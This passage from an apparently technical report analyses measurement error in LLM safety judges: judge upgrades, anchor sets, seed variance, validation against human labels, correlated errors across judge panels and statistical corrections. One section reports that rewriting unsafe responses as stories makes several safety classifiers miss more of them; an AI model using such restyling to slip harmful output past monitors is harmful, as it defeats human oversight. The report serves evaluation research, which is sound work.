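Here the new judge gives both models the same score, so the whole rise comes from the change of judge. If the old judge is still available, the evaluator should fill in the last cell too, because the two judges may differ more on one model's responses than on the other's.

Regrading only some of a leaderboard's results can also make changes in the grading criteria look like differences between the models. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) applied updated criteria to 800 stored runs in which AI agents had handled simulated airline customers. The update changed 77 results, some in each direction. It moved individual models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points and reversed the order of two models.

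### Retraining a safety classifier

Teams have good reason to retrain their judges. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones. On competition-style mathematics problems, every judge was less accurate on the newer responses. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, but that would explain only part of the drop, because judges trained on the newer responses did better on them. The retrained judges also did well on the older responses. Safety classifiers may go out of date in a similar way, so a team that never retrains avoids version shifts but may accumulate errors on newer models.

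A retrained classifier differs from the old one partly because of the new data and partly by chance. The training software uses random numbers for tasks such as ordering the examples, and a number called the seed determines those random numbers. Changing the seed produces a somewhat different classifier even when the data stay the same, and so does drawing a different sample of training examples. Measuring either source of variation requires training the classifier again, because repeated runs of a finished classifier all rely on the same training run.

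Developers of safety classifiers have begun to report how much results vary between random seeds. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives standard deviations for the F1 scores of its classifiers, each trained with three seeds. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are unsafe with the share of unsafe cases that are flagged. The standard deviations ranged from 0.10 to 2.32 points out of 100, and most were below 1.

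A steady F1 score can hide larger changes. *TRACE* (2026) also used three seeds, which changed both the training randomness and the way the data were split. These are the results for a classifier of complete responses from Qwen3 8B, as percentages with standard deviations:

| Test set | F1 | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 83.8 ± 0.4 | 3.5 ± 1.3 |
| S-Eval | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 6.1 ± 2.8 |

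On S-Eval, classifiers from two training runs would typically differ by about 3.1 points in the share of safe responses they wrongly flag, or 31 false alarms per thousand safe responses, compared with an average of 61. Yet AUROC, which measures how well the classifier ranks unsafe responses above safe ones, had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points out of 100. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from where the classifier's scores fall relative to the fixed cutoff of 0.5, which a team could reset after each training run.

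Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. The second and third runs also reused a component trained with the first seed, so complete retraining would probably produce more variation.

These figures don't show whether the classifiers flag the same responses. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) study models that are almost equally accurate but give the same person conflicting predictions. They measure how much a prediction could have changed if the training labels had come out differently.

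A team can do something similar by drawing three training samples and training three classifiers on each, using different seeds. Suppose classifiers trained on the same sample disagree on 4 percent of cases, and those trained on different samples disagree on 7 percent. By the rule for yes/no verdicts, seeds contribute a variance of 0.02 and samples another 0.015. If next year's classifier disagrees with this year's on 7 percent of cases, that is no more than retraining alone would produce.

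### Scoring a fixed anchor set with both versions

Evaluators usually handle a change of judge by having both versions score an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of cases. Unlike a human judge, an LLM judge has no memory of the anchors unless its training data included them, so the evaluator should keep them private.

Suppose the old judge flags 24 of 200 anchor cases and the new one flags 34:

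| | New judge flags | New judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge flags | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Old judge passes | 14 | 162 | 176 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

The shift is (14 − 4)/200, or 5 percentage points. Its standard error depends mainly on the 18 cases where the verdicts differ:

√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/200)/200 = √17.5/200 = 0.021

The standard error of the 5-point shift is 2.1 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points. If the two judges had scored separate sets of 200 cases, the standard error would have been 3.5 points, and the same shift would not have been clearly different from zero.

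The evaluator subtracts 5 points from the new judge's results to put them on the old scale. If the new judge flags 17 percent of 1,000 responses from a new model, the adjusted rate is 12 percent. The standard error is 1.2 points from the 1,000 responses and 2.1 points from the correction, or 2.4 points combined. Testing more responses can't bring the combined error below 2.1 points. Reducing the correction's error to 1 point would take about 875 anchor cases.

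Some of the 18 changed verdicts may be occasion noise. If each judge's verdicts change between runs on 4 percent of cases, about 8 verdicts would differ even without an upgrade. Scoring the anchors twice with each version shows how much of the disagreement comes from the upgrade.

The anchors should also resemble the cases in the real test. Zhang and Yang found Gemma 4 to be 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on anchors that included specially chosen clean and flawed proposals, compared with 0.11 on the wider pool. They suggest that as few as 24 varied anchors can be enough to identify the kind of change, but measuring a shift of a few points takes far more.

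*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) mixes anchors, which are human-labeled cases, into the stream of new cases from a continuously monitored product. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels moves, the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. When Li instead made the judge's prompt stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

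The evaluator can't run an ordinary significance test after every new score, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, doing so raised false alarms in 75 percent of streams where nothing had changed. Li's method instead keeps a running product that grows when the anchor scores keep moving in one direction, and it limits the chance that this number will ever reach the alarm level if the judge stays the same. The evaluator has to rescore anchors often enough, or the alarm for the product being tested may go off first and the evaluator will blame that product for a change in the judge.

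### When one correction fails

Subtracting 5 points assumes that the new judge is stricter by the same amount everywhere. The 200 anchors might instead divide like this:

| Harm category | Cases | Newly flagged | Dropped | Shift (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 100 | 13 | 0 | +13 | 3.4 |
| Weapons | 100 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2.2 |
| Both | 200 | 14 | 4 | +5 | 2.1 |

The single correction leaves the self-harm rate 8 points too high and the weapons rate 8 points too low. These errors cancel in the total only if the test has the same mix of cases as the anchors. On a test with 80 percent self-harm cases, the true shift would be 0.8 × 13 − 0.2 × 3, or 9.8 points, and the correction would remove only about half of it.

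Zhang and Yang found a real example of a shift that changes direction. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so the two shifts almost cancelled in the average. A straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the shift across proposals.

Correcting each category separately requires many more anchors. If the evaluator spreads 200 anchors over AILuminate's twelve hazard categories, each gets about 17, and the standard error within a category is around 7 points. Reducing it to 2.1 points in every category would take 2,400 anchors, or more if the judges are noisier in some categories than in others. At that point, it may be simpler to rescore all the stored responses with the new judge, which makes a correction unnecessary.

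### How current benchmarks handle a change of judge

AILuminate deals with the problem mainly by labelling its scores. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which describes version 1.1, every official score belongs to a specific release of the benchmark. MLCommons also keeps the tested systems' responses, partly to check its private panel of evaluator models, so it could in principle rescore them with a new panel.

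Most of AILuminate's grades are relative to a reference system, which partly protects them from a change of evaluators if the new panel also rescores the reference. A system rates "Good" if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Fair" if it produces more than 1.5 times as many. An evaluator that doubles every system's measured violation rate doesn't change these grades, but one that adds 5 percentage points to every rate can. If the reference goes from 2 to 7 percent and the tested system from 4 to 9, the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.3 and the grade improves from "Fair" to "Good", though neither system has changed. The top grade lacks this protection because it requires fewer than 0.1 percent violating responses, regardless of the reference system's rate.

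Petri, an open-source tool for auditing how models behave in risky scenarios, relies on rescoring stored transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains how to do this with a different judge without repeating the conversations. It also tells users who refine the rubric to re-run every side of a comparison. In the audit reported in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three judges from different companies scored every transcript. If one of three equally weighted judges changes, the average score moves by only a third of that judge's shift.

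Changing the judge sometimes makes little difference. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI systems that act in physical settings, replaced its GPT-5 judge with Claude Sonnet 5 and then with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Across five tested models, no score moved by more than 1.5 points, although three models that had been within 1.9 points of each other changed order under Gemini. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) had a second judge regrade answers to cybersecurity tests, and the two judges agreed on 99.6 percent of verdicts. *EmbodiSafety*'s judges compare each response with a reference answer, so they probably have less room to differ than judges that decide how harmful an open-ended response is.

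## Safety judges checked against human labels

Two judges that agree on 99.6 percent of verdicts, like those that graded the cybersecurity answers above, can still both be wrong. Suppose three judges score the same 100 responses, 20 of which are unsafe. All three flag the same 8 unsafe responses and pass everything else, and a second run returns the same verdicts, so system noise is zero. But they all miss the other 12 unsafe responses, so the measured unsafe rate is 8 percent instead of 20.

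With unsafe coded as 1 and safe as 0, the misses give an error² of 12/100, or 0.12. Bias is −0.12, so bias² is only about 0.014. The other 0.106 can't be disagreement between judges, because there is none. It arises because the shared error is −1 on 12 responses and zero on the other 88. In the first section's worked example, the judges were one point too high on every case, so this part was zero. The fuller identity is

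error² = bias² + variance of the shared error across cases + system noise²

A noise audit counts the middle term as part of the case effects, which are supposed to be the signal. If the three judges also flagged 12 safe responses, they would report an unsafe rate of exactly 20 percent. Bias and system noise would both be zero, but error² would be 0.24.

### 6,642 human labels

Someone outside the panel has to label the responses to find errors like these. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) uses human labels to check four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier released with the safety benchmark HarmBench. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, either plainly or using one of four adversarial methods. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, scored every response, and people labelled only responses that it had flagged. They rated these from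 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful.

People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78 percent of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. The paper swaps the percentages for these two counts, but its observation that more severe ratings are rarer fits the counts.

The researchers then tested the four judges on 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and method. Guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57 percent, though the paper also reports it as 53 percent.

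The effect of the type of test on accuracy also depended on the tested model. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for Gemma 27B. These responses were among the hardest to judge when they came from the Llama model, but not when they came from the Gemma model. Moving the cutoff between safe and unsafe wouldn't have fixed this. JailJudge's AUROC on the Llama model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the types of test, where 0.5 is chance.

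"Coin flip" describes these judges on contested cases, though, because StrongREJECT's filter had removed most of the obvious refusals. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a balanced sample of 100 responses without that filter and measured 83 percent accuracy for the HarmBench classifier and 92 percent for Llama Guard 3. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) shows the same effect of case difficulty within one study. Its automated labels matched a person's on 93 percent of a random sample but on only 60 percent of 25 responses picked from difficult categories.

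Some of the errors may also arise because the judge and the labellers define harm differently. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work, while a judge might count only responses that someone could use to do harm. Giving the judge the labellers' definition may not help much. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change their evaluations when the definition of safety differed from the one they already seemed to apply.

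The contested cases determine how successful an adversarial method appears. Researchers usually count a method as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses, a method that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of being counted as successful even if all the responses are safe. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that relies on many attempts had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people confirmed.

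Averaging the judges' scores didn't solve the problem, because the averages showed no clear relation to the human ratings. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Three of the judges were 51 to 59 percent accurate overall, but only 17 to 30 percent accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy on those responses would have been the same as their overall accuracy.

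On 971 responses, at most one of the four judges was right. If these responses came from the balanced set, they make up 35 percent of it, whereas four independent judges with the same average accuracy would produce 22 to 27 percent. Even with independent judges, voting would have improved accuracy little, because a majority vote of three independent judges that are each right 55 percent of the time is right only 57 percent of the time.

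The researchers also propose a benchmark limited to the 41 requests that judges handle best, where average accuracy rises to 70 percent. They chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so 70 percent is probably too high. The benchmark would also leave out the harms that judges are worst at recognising.

### The same content in a different style

Eiras and colleagues changed only how responses were written. They had a language model rewrite 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person then labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99 percent of the time. Four judges scored every version at temperature zero. Stories had the largest effect:

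| Judge | Unsafe responses missed, original → story | Safe responses flagged, original → story | Change in total flagged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | −16 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | −13 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | −8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | +4 |

The first three judges became more lenient towards everything, safe or unsafe. Averaging all four would still leave a drop of about 8 points, so a panel would remove only part of the effect.

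Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because the judges ran at temperature zero, but the result still depends on which 50 unsafe responses they used. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase is a difference of 12 responses. If no verdict changed in the other direction, its 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 36 points. Llama Guard's improvement from 4 to 2 percent is a difference of one response.

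### When the error depends on the tested model

Tested models have styles too. Let c be the share of unsafe responses that a judge catches, f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, and θ the true unsafe rate. The share it flags is

flag rate = f + θ(c − f)

If c and f are the same for two models, the judge shrinks the difference between them by the factor c − f but keeps their order. Now suppose that two models both give unsafe responses 20 percent of the time, but one writes plainly and the other tells stories. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, the flag rates are

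plain: 0.22 + 0.2 × (0.88 − 0.22) = 35.2%

stories: 0.14 + 0.2 × (0.64 − 0.14) = 24.0%

With 1,000 responses from each model, the usual standard error of this 11-point gap is about 2 points, so the story-telling model would look clearly safer. Rerunning a repeatable judge would give the same gap.

This is the tendency to favour one model that, as the first section noted, doesn't average out over more cases. In the language of variance, it needs a judge-by-model term of its own. If one judge scores n responses from each of two models once, the variance of the difference between the averages is

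2 × judge-by-model + 2 × (case + judge-by-case + occasion)/n

where judge-by-case now covers only what the judge-by-model term leaves over. Perfect repeatability removes the occasion term and more cases shrink the rest of the bracket, but neither affects the first term. Using k judges divides the first term by k. That helps only with reactions on which the judges differ. If the whole panel is too lenient towards one model, the decomposition treats the leniency as a real difference between the models.

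*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a similar example, in which two equally safe systems get expected attack success rates of 46 and 60 percent. It criticises studies of adversarial testing for rarely reporting the judge's error rates separately for each tested model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a judge reversing the ranking of two models in real data, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (c − f = 0.09) and did better with Qwen's (c − f = 0.38).

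A judge's errors depend on the model it is grading, partly because the two can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it gave the same one. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

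### How many judges a panel is worth

Kim and colleagues also measured how often models make the same mistake, using more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure of 87 percent. A majority vote of its 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

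The cost to a panel follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

Independent judges would give σ² divided by their number. Equating the two gives the earlier formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

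k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Judges | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Ceiling | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 language questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel was 72.0 percent accurate and its best member was 71.8 percent accurate, while a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time.

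Adding more judges barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes on the same kinds of question. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but more distinctive ones raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

A panel can be useful even if its effective number of votes is low. The panel in *SynthAVE* had 2.6 effective votes and still outperformed each of its members.

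A high effective number doesn't make a panel accurate either, because the correlation is calculated after subtracting each judge's average error. Suppose three judges each independently catch a random 40 percent of unsafe responses. Their errors on unsafe responses are uncorrelated, so they count as three full votes, but the majority catches only 35 percent.

### Noise in the human labels

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that human labels are noisy too. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions that should be easy for people. In one part, 244 online workers rated whether 2,000 short sentences, such as "He drinks milk", were plausible, with five workers per sentence. In another, six people at the researchers' own institutions labelled questions about everyday situations. Noise in the labels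 changed estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent.

The study's figures for "pattern noise" aren't comparable with this report's. The study's original measure is the standard deviation of the sentences' average labels, which mostly reflects real differences between the sentences. If everyone agreed that 60 of 100 sentences were plausible and 40 weren't, this measure would be 0.49. A modified version measures how unevenly disagreement is spread over the sentences, so it would be zero if people split evenly on every sentence.

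Safety labels are at least as noisy on difficult cases. In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual annotators matched the dataset's labels on 72.6 percent of responses written to be borderline. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a κ of 0.55 between annotators on prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified.

The human labels treated as the truth can also depend on who the annotator is. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 pairs of prompts and responses as harmful and another marked 103. The published agreement rates imply about 1,050 pairs, so the harmful rate is 15 percent by the first person's labels and 10 percent by the second's. They also imply 78 disagreements, and in 68 of them only the first person saw harm, so most of the disagreement was level noise. The LLM judge marked 163 pairs and agreed with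 the first person more often than the two people agreed with each other. It may judge harm well, or it may only be about as severe as the first person.

Still, noisy labels don't rescue the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. If a judge is right with probability a, the labels are right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 percent of them. If b, the share of human labels that are correct, is 0.95, then judges that agreed with the labels 57 percent of the time were right about 58 percent of the time. Even if b were as low as 0.726, as in *BabelSafe*, the judges would have been right only 65 percent of the time.

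The errors that people and judges make may not be independent, though. If a confident tone misleads both, their agreement will overstate the judges' accuracy. Some cases may also not have a single right label, as with the physicians' split grades.

Collecting several labels per response at least shows how much people disagree. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers labelled 40 responses and reached a reliability of 0.88 on whether each was unsafe. A single reviewer labelled each of the other 819, so nobody can tell how noisy those labels are.

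### What a labelled subset can estimate

If people label some of a model's responses, an evaluator can estimate c and f for each judge on that model, and rearrange the earlier formula to correct the flag rate:

θ = (flag rate − f)/(c − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the earlier example, it recovers the true rate of 20 percent for both models if the evaluator measures error rates separately for each. If the evaluator measures c and f only on the plain-writing model and reuses them for the story-telling model, the story-telling model's estimate becomes (0.24 − 0.22)/0.66, or 3 percent, and the false gap between the models grows from 11 points to 17. Correcting with shared error rates also made the estimate worse in Fiedler's biology test, moving it from −12.7 points to −33.0, further from the true +4.8.

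The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With n verdicts, and labels for m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe responses, Lee and colleagues' variance for the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²c(1 − c)/m₁]/(c − f)²

where p is the flag rate. For the plain-writing model, with 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error is about 5.6 points. Labelling 200 random responses and ignoring the judge would give 2.8 points. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler found the most dependable, starts from the labelled average and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. Here it would reduce the standard error to about 2.4 points, so a judge this inaccurate adds little to 200 human labels.

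An evaluator can check a new judge on responses that people have already labelled, but each new model under test produces responses that people have to label. Comparing ten models with 200 labels each takes 2,000 labels, however many judges the evaluator tries.

Error rates from one set of responses may not hold for another. When checked against human labels, Maple and colleagues' panel of judges missed 16.4 percent of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. With those error rates, the panel would flag at least 37.9 percent of any set of responses, but in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65 percent of responses to adversarial prompts. Correcting the benchmark figure with those rates would therefore give a negative unsafe rate. The labelled responses came from a different set of tested systems and included none from two of the adversarial methods.

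Labels also can't reveal errors that the labellers share with the judge, since the correction treats the human verdict as the truth. The correction adjusts only the total, so it can't be used to identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

The share of unsafe responses that a judge misses is hardest to measure when unsafe responses are rare. If 1 percent of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 500 labelled responses will include about five unsafe ones. A judge that catches all five could still miss up to 45 percent of unsafe responses, at 95 percent confidence. Labelling only the responses a judge flagged takes fewer labels but doesn't reveal the unsafe ones it missed. To find those, people have to label responses the judge passed, nearly all of which will be safe.
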